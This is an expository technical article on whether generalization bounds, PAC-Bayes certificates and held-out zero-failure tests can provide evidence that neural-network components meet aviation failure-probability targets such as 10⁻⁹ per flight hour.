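# Generalization bounds, held-out tests and conformal prediction as evidence for failure-probability targets

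## Failure-probability targets and what a statistical guarantee says

Safety-critical industries such as aviation set numerical limits on how often a dangerous failure may happen. For large aeroplanes, the strictest limit is about one failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers can compare such a limit with the known failure rates of pumps, wires and circuits. This comparison is harder for a neural network that detects runways in camera images, because it learned its behaviour from a large collection of example images and nobody wrote down the rules it applies. What data would show that the network meets such a limit?

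A learned component is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting to data, usually a neural network and the processing steps before and after it. Three statistical tools can quantify its errors. A generalization bound is an upper limit on the error rate, computed from the training data. A held-out test measures errors on data that the developers kept out of training. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, built to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. Each tool yields a probability, but whether it makes sense to compare that probability with the regulator's figure depends on what each one measures.

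### The targets for large aeroplanes

Aviation regulators set probability limits for failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect of one or more failures on the aircraft or the people in it, such as a missing warning or a loss of control. The current American guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failure conditions by severity and sets a maximum acceptable average probability per flight hour for each class. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) specifications for large aeroplanes, has the same classes and figures.

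| Severity class | Typical effect | Official term for the allowed frequency | Usual target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress or injuries on board | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overburdened crew, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
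| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA may accept a calculated value up to twice the target for a major condition and up to three times the target for a hazardous or catastrophic one. The figure for minor conditions is for reference only, and a manufacturer need not calculate anything to show that it holds. For catastrophic conditions, the rule also requires that no single failure, however rare, can cause one. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added the hazardous class to the American regulation in August 2024, when Europe already had it.

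The one-in-a-billion target is each catastrophic failure condition's share of a limit for all of an aircraft's systems. According to EASA, earlier aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, so the limit for all systems together is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Checking that total requires analysing every system on the aircraft together. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and allotted 10⁻⁹ to each.

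Other accounts reach the same figure, about 10⁻⁹ per hour, from different inputs. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from the 1970s rate of roughly four accidents per million hours and says the authorities chose a target below it. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives the figure from fleet size. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and none is to occur in the life of the fleet, the target for each condition is about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The target has stayed the same even though, as Rushby points out, recent fleets are far larger and fly more.

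So the target is a convention with a reasonable history, and regulators treat it as one. The FAA does not regard its figures as accident-rate goals, and it does not accept a calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient where experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. Regulators would presumably treat a statistical guarantee for a neural network the same way, as one piece of evidence alongside engineering judgement and the design of the surrounding system.

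The target is also an average. The agency defines it as the number of times the failure condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they fly. That average includes night landings, dirty lenses and unfamiliar airports in the proportions in which the fleet meets them. A test used as evidence for the target has to reproduce those proportions or correct for them.

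### Why software has an assurance level and no failure probability

Engineers calculate the probability of a hardware failure condition with a fault tree, a diagram used to combine the failure rates of individual parts. They don't calculate such a probability for software. Software fails because of a mistake in the program or its requirements, not because it wears out, and it fails whenever the conditions that expose the mistake occur. The FAA acknowledges that testing every state of a complex system is impossible or impractical. Applicants may instead rely on development assurance, which is planned, documented work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

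The industry guideline DO-178B has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could lead to a catastrophic condition, down to E. Rushby counts 66 objectives for level A, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D, covering work such as reviews, tests and tracing each requirement to code. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B, keeps the approach and adds supplements on newer methods. The stated aim of DO-178C, quoted in a NASA study of the guideline's implicit argument, is software with a "level of confidence in safety" that complies with the airworthiness rules, but no percentage is attached to that confidence. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), the guidelines for software and programmable hardware intentionally avoid failure probabilities. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with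 Components from Machine Learning*, add that no practical method exists for finding the failure probability of new software. The one statistical method they mention in the standards requires a record of earlier use of exactly the same program.

This leaves a puzzle, which Rushby calls a conundrum. The failure conditions come with tolerable rates, while the objectives all concern correctness, and the higher levels simply require more of them. Why should more evidence of correctness mean a lower rate of failure? His answer, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, is that assurance raises the probability that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Since perfect software never fails,

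P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, given that it is imperfect).

Industries differ in which factor they rely on. Nuclear regulators assume the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and demand extensive random testing to show that the second is below about 10⁻³ per demand. Aviation assumes that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, and relies entirely on a low probability of imperfection. Rushby doubted that level A assurance could make that probability low enough. From recorded incidents, he estimated the overall failure rate of recent aircraft software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse, and he thought assurance alone might reduce the probability of imperfection only to about 10⁻⁴.

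Learned components upset this division. In a conventional program, an engineer can justify each line by pointing to a requirement. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, explain that this fails for a neural network because no one can trace a learned weight back to a requirement or write down every way a runway may look in every light and weather. Developers also expect the finished network to make some mistakes, so the first factor in Rushby's inequality is 1 and the bound depends only on the second. A learned component is therefore in the same position as software under nuclear regulation, and aviation again needs the failure probability it had managed to do without.

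### How a deterministic network comes to have a failure rate

An engineer might object that a network has no failure probability. Its weights are fixed after training, so it always gives the same answer for the same image, and that answer is either right or wrong.

Pai accepts the premise and attributes the randomness to the inputs. Suppose a sign detector fails on exactly those images in which the sun is low behind the sign. If such images make up 2 in 10,000 of those the aircraft encounters, the detector fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴, although nothing inside it is random. If the aircraft moves to an airport whose taxiways face the sunset, the probability rises without any change to the network. In general, the failure probability is the total probability of the inputs the network gets wrong. Conventional software also has a failure probability in this sense, which is why Rushby can speak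 of a randomly selected demand.

Machine-learning theorists call the same quantity true error, the probability that a model is wrong on a new input from a stated distribution, which specifies the possible inputs and how often each occurs. Pai proves that the two are the same for a classifier that answers yes or no. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0, the expected loss on a new input, also called generalization error, is exactly the failure probability. This short proof gives a safety engineer grounds for including the network in a fault tree.

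Nobody can compute the true error, because that would take every possible input and its frequency. Developers have only the measured error, the share of wrong answers in some sample. A network can come close to memorizing its training data, so its measured error there can be misleadingly low. Developers usually compare versions of the model on a second set, the validation set, and the version they pick may have scored well there partly by luck. The measured error estimates the true error without such a bias only on a held-out test set, which is data that they used neither for training nor for choosing a version.

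Even then, the estimate depends on assumptions about how the data were generated. The usual assumption is that the samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution, as with repeated rolls of one die. Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, a weaker condition under which every ordering of the samples is equally likely. Images drawn at random from an archive without replacement are exchangeable but not independent, since each draw changes what remains.

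Camera footage in its recorded order is neither independent nor exchangeable, because successive frames resemble one another and shuffling them would destroy that resemblance. Pai treats the images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft as identically distributed but dependent. Ten thousand frames from a single taxi run therefore hold much less information than ten thousand frames from as many separate runs. The most important condition in practice may be that test data and operational data share one distribution. Otherwise, the measured error applies to conditions other than those in which the aircraft operates.

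### Two probabilities in one guarantee

Even a perfect random sample can mislead. A test set may happen to contain few of the images that defeat the network, and its measured error will then be too low. Statistical bounds allow for this with a margin and a second probability. In the form that Vidot and colleagues give, slightly simplified, such a bound reads

P(true error ≤ measured error + margin) ≥ 1 − δ.

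The outer probability is over the random draw of the data. The confidence is 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed chance that the bound is false. The safety target p is the highest failure probability the design allows. The bound inside the outer probability supports this target only if the measured error plus the margin is at most p.

A manufacturer might test a runway detector and conclude, with δ = 0.05, that its true error is at most 1 in 1,000. Here δ is the maximum probability that the calculation gives a limit below the true error, not the share of images on which the detector fails. If a hundred manufacturers each applied the same calculation to their own network and a fresh random test set, on average at most five would announce a limit below their network's true error. The guarantee does not bound how far the true error exceeds the limit in those cases, and no manufacturer can tell from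 the test alone whether its own limit is too low.

A small δ cannot make up for a large p. A guarantee with p = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹ makes it nearly certain only that the network errs no more than one time in ten. Reducing δ also takes much less additional data than reducing the margin. In the standard formula that Pai uses, the number of samples grows with the logarithm of 1/δ but with the inverse square of the margin, so reducing δ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ takes less than three times the data, while making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much.

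The choice of δ is a matter of judgement. Pai sets it at 10⁻³, in proportion to the safety objective in his example. This is a sensible habit more than a derivation. One consideration is that failures at rate p are spread across a fleet's flights, whereas δ concerns a false guarantee, which would be false for every flight for as long as the fleet uses that network. The word "confidence" can also mislead, because in a certification document it means a reasoned judgement that the developers have found the errors. Pai drops the machine-learning sense of the word to avoid confusion.

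### From flight hours to single decisions

Aviation targets limit failures per flight hour, while tests of a network measure failures per image or per decision. A network that makes 10 decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If every wrong decision counts as a failure, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour becomes 10⁻⁹ / 36,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision. Even the mildest target, 10⁻³ per hour, becomes 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per decision. The errors need not be independent for this conversion to hold, because the expected number of errors in an hour is always the sum of the error probabilities of the individual decisions.

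For functions that work only in one phase of flight, the FAA applies the target per flight, so that the risk is not averaged over long hours of cruising. If a landing aid has a target of 10⁻⁹ and makes 10 decisions a second in the last minute before touchdown, it makes 600 decisions per flight, and each can have a failure probability of at most about 1.7 × 10⁻¹².

No test of practical size could directly confirm error rates this low, and a sensible design does not depend on a network achieving them. Because no single failure may be catastrophic, designers must already include a safeguard that keeps a wrong answer from causing an accident. If an independent monitor catches all but one in 10,000 of the network's dangerous errors, the allowable error rate per decision in the first example rises from 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. In theory, combining several decisions helps even more. Pai describes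 a system that warns pilots of "no entry" signs and accepts a sign once the network has found it in six of twelve images. If misses are independent, a network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten can meet a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. But if misses affect all twelve images together, for example because of glare, the system overlooks one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

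## Bounds computed from the training data

Developers who could certify a network from its training data would not have to hold back any images for testing. A generalization bound adds a margin to the training error because the network may have memorized the training images. The margin grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks with the number of examples. Vidot and colleagues list such bounds among the promising tools for certifying learned components. The bounds differ mainly in how they measure complexity, and at aviation's strictest target the choice of measure can change the amount of data required by a factor of several hundred thousand.

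### Counting the possible models

The simplest bound applies when training can end in only finitely many models and the final model makes no errors on n independent training examples. Call the set of possible models H and its size |H|. Consider one model in H whose true error is above p. It gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − p, and all n of them right with probability less than (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Any particular bad model is therefore unlikely to get through. But H may contain a great many bad models, and the chance that at least one of them gets through can be as large as the sum of their separate chances, which is at most |H| e^(−pn). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

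n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / p.

With that much data, every model in H that fits the examples perfectly, including the one found by training, has a true error of at most p, with confidence 1 − δ. Theorists call this guarantee probably approximately correct, or PAC, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to p.

A network with a million weights, each stored in 8 bits, is small by current standards. Its weights can take 256^1,000,000 combinations of values, so ln|H| is about 5.5 million. The confidence term hardly matters, since ln(1/δ) is only 3 at δ = 0.05. A target of p = 10⁻⁹ then requires about 5.5 × 10¹⁵ examples, which a camera taking ten images a second would need about 18 million years to collect. Even p = 10⁻³ requires 5.5 billion examples. For a single model fixed in advance, ln|H| is zero and the requirement falls to about 3/p examples, the same number as in a held-out test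 on which the model makes no errors.

The same formula limits how many models a developer can choose from. With a million examples and a target failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the product pn is 10. The confidence term accounts for 3 of that, leaving 7 for ln|H|, which allows about 1,100 candidate models. Training a neural network searches a far larger set.

### The VC dimension

Counting breaks down when weights can vary continuously, because H is then infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by counting behaviours: two models that give the same labels to every example in a sample count as one. The VC dimension d, named after them, is the largest number of inputs that the models in H can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane, for example, can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but can't do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. For samples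 larger than d, the number of different labellings grows much more slowly than the number of conceivable ones, and this makes a bound possible. One common form, for classifiers that answer yes or no, is

true error ≤ training error + √[(d (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n].

For d = 1 million and n = 1 billion, the numerator is about 8.6 million, the fraction is 0.0086 and its square root is about 0.09. So even if a model made no errors on a billion training examples, the bound would only guarantee an error rate below about 9%. Reducing the margin to 10⁻³ would take about 1.8 × 10¹³ examples. A sharper version of the bound, for models with no training errors, still only guarantees an error rate below about 2.5% in the same case.

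VC bounds are worse for real networks, because a large network can often fit any labels assigned to its training images, even random ones. When it can, its VC dimension d is at least the training set size n, and at d = n the margin is already 130%. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes VC bounds for deep networks as intractable or vacuous, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about several classical measures of complexity. Measuring complexity by the size of the weights does not solve the problem. Bazinet and colleagues computed a bound of this type for an image classifier that misclassifies 5.8% of its test images and got 3.8 × 10²¹ percent.

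### PAC-Bayes: a penalty for distance from a prior

The VC bound treats all models in H alike, including those that training would never produce. PAC-Bayes theory lets the developer weight them by fixing a prior P, a probability distribution over networks, before seeing the data. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025), for example, uses a bell curve for each network weight, centred on a random starting value. Training then produces a posterior Q, typically another set of bell curves with new centres and widths. The bound applies to a randomized classifier, which draws its weights from Q.

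The penalty for complexity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as training concentrates Q on networks that were improbable under P. If Q puts all its probability on a single network to which P gave a probability of one in a million, the penalty is ln(1,000,000), or about 14.

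With confidence 1 − δ, the bound in its strongest common form is

kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n,

where both errors are averages over Q and kl, in small letters, compares two error rates:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The developer knows the training error and everything on the right-hand side, so they can compute the limit on the true error, which is the highest value that satisfies the inequality. Many papers use a simpler version, in which the true error is at most the training error plus the square root of half the right-hand side. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) derives this version from the kl form. The simpler version gives a much looser limit at low error rates. If the training error is zero and the right-hand side is 0.00015, the kl form gives a limit of about 0.015%,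 and the square-root form gives about 0.9%.

A penalty based on the number of models is a special case of this one. If P spreads its probability evenly over a finite set H and training selects one model from it, KL(Q‖P) equals ln|H|. The developer can instead choose a more useful prior, such as one that favours networks with short descriptions in some fixed code. A network that takes L bits to describe then has a penalty of roughly L × ln 2, however many weights it has. Most successful bounds for large networks use this idea.

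Even with the best possible prior, a penalty of zero and no training errors, the bound is still about ln(2√n/δ)/n. At δ = 0.05, that is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for 60,000 examples, the size of the standard MNIST training set of handwritten digits. A bound of 10⁻⁹ requires about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ examples, roughly five times as many as a held-out test with no errors would need.

| Target p per decision | Examples needed by counting models (a million 8-bit weights) | Examples needed by PAC-Bayes with zero penalty |
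|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁹ | 8.2 × 10³ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |

Both columns assume δ = 0.05, independent examples and no training errors. A zero penalty also means the network learned nothing from the data used for the certificate, so it must already have made no errors on them. A network that learns from those data will need more examples than the right-hand column shows.

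### The first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks

Until 2017, every bound computed for a realistic neural network was vacuous. That year, Dziugaite and Roy computed a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for a network trained on MNIST. They added random noise to the weights and optimized the posterior to minimize the bound. Noise helps because a network that still works after small changes to its weights can have a wide posterior, and a wide posterior lies closer to the prior. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the network's test error at about 2.5% and the bound at about 17%.

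In 2019, Zhou and colleagues compressed a network and used the length of the compressed file as the measure of complexity. Their MNIST bound was looser, at about 46% for a network with a test error of about 1%, but they extended the method to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues restricted the weights to a small subspace, so that a few numbers determined the whole network, and then rounded those numbers coarsely. This reduced the MNIST bound to 11.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their bound was about 58%, compared with the 90% error of random guessing.

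The tightest MNIST result of this period came from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues in 2021, with a bound of about 2.3% for a test error of about 1.4%. One of their techniques was to learn the prior from one part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. The bound is still valid because the prior does not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. But García-Pérez and colleagues point out that on CIFAR-10 the resulting posterior barely differs from the prior and performs no better. Nearly all the learning takes place on the first part, so they regard the technique as a more complicated train-test split, with the second part in effect serving as the test set.

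An aircraft would normally carry one fixed network, trained in the ordinary way, but Dziugaite and Roy certified a randomized network, and Zhou and Lotfi certified compressed ones. These guarantees do not automatically apply to the original network, which may behave differently on some inputs.

### Language models

Large language models seem especially hard to bound because they have billions of weights. Their training texts also violate the independence assumption, since each token (a word or piece of a word) depends on those before it. Lotfi and colleagues published two solutions to this dependence problem in 2024. One treats whole documents as the independent examples. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so this approach requires compressing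 the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades its performance. The other solution counts tokens, which are far more numerous, and bounds the average loss that would result if each next token were redrawn while the text before it stayed the same.

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. Their worked example has 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per compressed parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The bound is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) above the training loss of about 2. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11, so the bound is far from vacuous, but this margin is nearly as large as the training loss.

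A shorter code for a model gives a tighter bound. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to encode a model through its training. A student model generates candidate training texts, a teacher model trained on real data selects among them, and the code records only the selections. Each selection takes fewer bits when the two models agree more closely. For models trained with the usual ratio of data to parameters, the code takes about one bit per parameter. The resulting bounds for billion-parameter models are tighter than earlier ones based on 4-bit compression, even if that compression is generously assumed to lose no accuracy. The bounds also improve as models grow, but they cover only the student, not the teacher.

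These bounds control the average loss per token, which measures how well the model predicts text. Their main limitation for a safety target is that this loss does not translate into a probability of a harmful answer. The token-level guarantee also keeps the training contexts fixed, so it does not extend to new documents.

### The tightest bounds of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on certifying the network that developers would deploy. Bazinet and colleagues train a second, simpler model as a stand-in, with a good error bound of its own, then measure how often the two models disagree on unlabelled images. The original network can be wrong only where the stand-in is wrong or where the two differ, so its error is at most the sum of the limits on the stand-in's error and on the rate of disagreement. On MNIST, a network with a test error of 0.5% had an error bound of 3.45% when the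 stand-in was a compressed model. On CIFAR-10, where the test error was 5.8%, the bound was 28% with a PAC-Bayes stand-in and 35% with a compressed one.

The paper's tightest bounds, 1.8% on MNIST and 17.4% on CIFAR-10, used a stand-in model trained on a random subset of the images, which left all the other labelled images available to test it. The paper acknowledges that this amounts to a test-set bound.

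Bazinet and colleagues also tried sample compression, which applies to models that can be reconstructed from a small part of the training set. The remaining examples then act as a kind of test set, with a correction for the freedom to choose which ones to leave out. This gave bounds of 3.9% on MNIST and 57% on CIFAR-10. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (2026) proves that the best general upper bound for an important class of such methods cannot be improved, so tighter certificates for that class would have to come from models that depend on fewer examples or from extra assumptions.

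Göring and colleagues bound a network's error using its internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for an image just before its final answer. They divide the training data into five parts and train a network on four of them. A simple rule then classifies each image in the fifth part by the labels of the training images with the most similar representations. The bound is the sum of upper limits on three rates: how often this rule is wrong, how often it disagrees with the network trained on four parts, and how often that network disagrees with the one trained on everything. For a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 4.3%, the measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and statistical margins bring the total to 12.4%. Every step depends on held-out data. The last comparison used the 10,000 test images without their labels, and a direct test using those labels would have given a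 limit below 5%.

The paper also suggests why PAC-Bayes bounds that rely on noise in the weights are loose. Adding a little noise to a CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the simple rule applied to the same network's representation still reached 84%. Most of the damage was in the final layer, which a PAC-Bayes bound also has to cover.

Among bounds computed without held-out data, the one closest to its test result comes from a different field. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) bound the error of judges, language models that decide whether another model's output is safe. They leave an existing judge unchanged and train only a tiny add-on, whose values they round and store with a single shared scale. For one model with eight billion parameters, this reduces the add-on's weights and scales from 576 bits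 to 80. On the largest data set, with about 300,000 examples, the best judge had a test error of 16.2% and a bound of 16.9%. On the smallest, with 792 examples, a comparable judge had a test error of 15.8% and a bound of 36%.

| Result | Task | Test error | Bound | Held-out data in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues | Safety judge, 300,567 examples | 16.2% | 16.9% | None |
| Lamb and colleagues | Safety judge, 792 examples | 15.8% | 36.0% | None |
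| Bazinet and colleagues, compressed stand-in | MNIST | 0.5% | 3.45% | Unlabelled |
| Bazinet and colleagues, PAC-Bayes stand-in | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 28.1% | Unlabelled |
| Göring and colleagues, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | Labelled and unlabelled |
| Göring and colleagues, representation learned elsewhere | CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 1.4% | Labelled |
| Göring and colleagues, representation learned elsewhere | ImageNet | 20.9% | 23.1% | Labelled |

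The smallest of these bounds, 1.4%, is 14 times the mildest aviation target of 10⁻³, even before converting flight hours to single decisions. The networks' own errors explain part of the gap, since no method can certify an error rate of 0.1% for a model that is wrong 0.9% of the time. But the amount of data would soon limit the bound for a better network too. If a judge with an 80-bit add-on had made no errors on the 300,000 examples, the bound would still be about 1 in 4,000.

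The result for judges also requires that the existing judge's developers did not train it on any of the examples used for the certificate, because that judge is part of the prior. Outsiders often cannot verify this when the judge's training data are secret.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report a result that seems to break the pattern, a bound of 30% for an unmodified ImageNet network with a validation error of 20%. Their method divides the space of possible inputs into regions and counts the examples in each. However, the computable version of the bound adds a margin to the training error that does not depend on the model. A lookup table that had memorized the training images and gave wrong answers everywhere else would have zero training error, so it would get a better bound than the real network. A bound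 that was valid for every model could not allow this, so the 30% figure is weak evidence at best. Bazinet and colleagues also tested this kind of bound and got 87% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10, about the error rate of random guessing.

Held-out data remain the better basis for a numerical estimate. García-Pérez and colleagues consider the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary train-test split, and *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) repeats that assessment. The judges trained on 300,000 examples are an exception, but only at error rates far above any safety target.

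### Can uniform convergence explain deep learning?

Some researchers suspect that many of the bounds above are loose because they rely on uniform convergence, which means that the training error is close to the true error for all models in some set at once. The bounds require this because nobody knows beforehand which model the training will find. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, questioned whether any such bound can account for the success of deep networks. They found in experiments that existing bounds can increase as the training set grows, whereas a useful bound should decrease.

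They also constructed examples in which uniform convergence provably fails. In one, each input consists of a simple signal and a large amount of random noise spread over very many dimensions. A linear classifier trained on such data learns the signal, but its weights also keep a trace of the noise in each training example. This trace does almost no harm on fresh inputs, because new noise is nearly unrelated to the old. If the noise in every training example is reversed while the signal and label stay the same, the resulting data set is exactly as probable as the original, but the classifier gets all of it wrong because the trace now works against the signal.

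A uniform bound must hold for nearly all data sets that could have occurred and for all models that training could have produced. It therefore has to cover this classifier on the reversed data, where the measured error is 100% and the true error is close to zero, so the margin must be nearly 100%. Nagarajan and Kolter show that this happens even if the set of models contains only those that training actually outputs, all with a small true error, so choosing a smaller set cannot help.

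The proof concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, while certification needs a limit in only one. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), extends the argument to PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state in one direction, and finds that they too become nearly vacuous in these examples. The argument is therefore relevant to certification, even though a safety engineer might consider the gap in this example harmless because the true error is much lower than the measured one.

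Another reply is that the examples are artificial. They prove that uniform convergence can fail but don't show how often it does for networks that people use. The results for language models are some counterevidence, since the bounds of Finzi and of Qiu get tighter as models and data grow together. The stand-in method of Bazinet and colleagues may also offer a way around the problem, because it needs a good bound only for the simpler model and measures the rest directly. None of this refutes the proof, and a full explanation of why large networks generalize still seems to be missing.

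This dispute matters less for certification than it might appear. If uniform convergence fails for some network, the developer gets a limit that is too high to be useful but still valid. A low valid bound is evidence about the network even if it doesn't explain why the network generalizes. The numbers of examples in the PAC-Bayes table are a more serious obstacle, and settling the dispute would not change them.

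### What these bounds offer that a test set cannot

The clearest advantage of these bounds is that every example can be used both to train the model and to compute the bound. Lamb and colleagues measured this advantage by holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and computing a test-set bound on the held-out part. On their two smallest data sets, with 792 and 1,344 examples, the bound from training data was tighter until the held-out share reached about 10%. With 29,000 examples, the test-set bound became equally tight at about 1%, and with 300,000 the two bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other. The benefit is therefore greatest where labelled data are scarce and the developer can accept a loose limit. A strict target requires so many examples under either method that holding some out for a test is a minor loss.

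A developer can also use these bounds to compare many versions of a model on the same data. A test set used to pick the best version is no longer independent evidence about that version, unless the calculation corrects for the choice. In a bound based on description length, the developer makes this correction by adding the bits needed to record which version was chosen, which is at most ten bits for a thousand versions.

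These bounds can also guide design. The bound of Göring and colleagues has three parts, which can help to locate a problem. For one image network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph task with 100 classes, all three parts were large, which pointed to a poor and unstable representation. The bound fell from 99% to 30.5% when the same type of network used a representation learned from other images. Qiu and colleagues used their code to predict when repeated training on the same text would start to cause memorization, and found the best bound after about one pass through the data. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, in *Non-vacuous generalization bounds for adversarial risk in stochastic neural networks*, extend the approach to inputs that an attacker has slightly altered, again using only the training data.

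However, designing for the bound can conflict with designing for safety, because a developer who chooses a judge by its bound alone may deploy a less accurate one. Lamb and colleagues also trained judges with a standard, larger add-on, which takes between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe on their biggest data set. The bound for these judges was vacuous in every case, yet their test error on that data set was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than that of the judges with the best bounds.

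## Bounds from held-out tests and operating experience

A held-out test requires no measure of complexity, because the network is already fixed when the test begins. The tester treats the network as a black box, counts its failures and calculates an upper bound on its true error. The same calculation works for a fleet in service, where every flight hour or mile counts as another test. Even so, the strictest targets require more data than anyone can collect.

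### The zero-failure test

As in the counting argument for generalization bounds, a system that fails with probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 1,000 passes in a row is about 37%, so 1,000 passes are only weak evidence that p is lower than that. The chance of 2,995 passes in a row is 5%. If a tester accepts only systems that pass all 2,995 tests, a system that fails this often or more has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, so the test has 95% confidence.

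In general, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln δ / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

At 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the test needs about 3/p cases. At 99% it needs about 4.6/p.

A system that fails once can still meet the target, but the tester then has to set the probability of at most one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, equal to δ. This raises the required number of tests to about 4.7/p, and a second failure raises it to about 6.3/p.

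| Target p | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence | Two failures, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10³ | 4.6 × 10³ | 4.7 × 10³ | 6.3 × 10³ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁹ | 6.3 × 10⁹ |

If the target is per flight hour, the numbers in the table are flight hours. Rushby's example fleet of a hundred aircraft flies about 10⁷ hours in its working life, so a test at 10⁻⁹ would take as many hours as 300 such fleets fly in their lifetimes. Counting decisions instead of hours doesn't shorten the test, because each hour contains many decisions but the target per decision is stricter by the same factor.

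Before the test starts, the tester has to decide how many failures to allow. If the tester plans for 3/p cases but extends the test to 4.7/p when one failure turns up, a system exactly at the limit has two ways to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

The zero-failure test also often rejects good systems. A system that fails at half the target rate passes only 22% of the time, and one that fails at a tenth of the target rate passes 74% of the time. A plan that allows two failures in 6.3/p cases would pass the second system 97% of the time, so a manufacturer who can collect twice the data has good reason to choose it.

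### Exact and general-purpose bounds

Given k failures in n tests, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the limit is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ for one failure in 10,000 tests and about 3 × 10⁻⁴ for none. Statisticians call this limit exact because it uses the binomial distribution without approximation.

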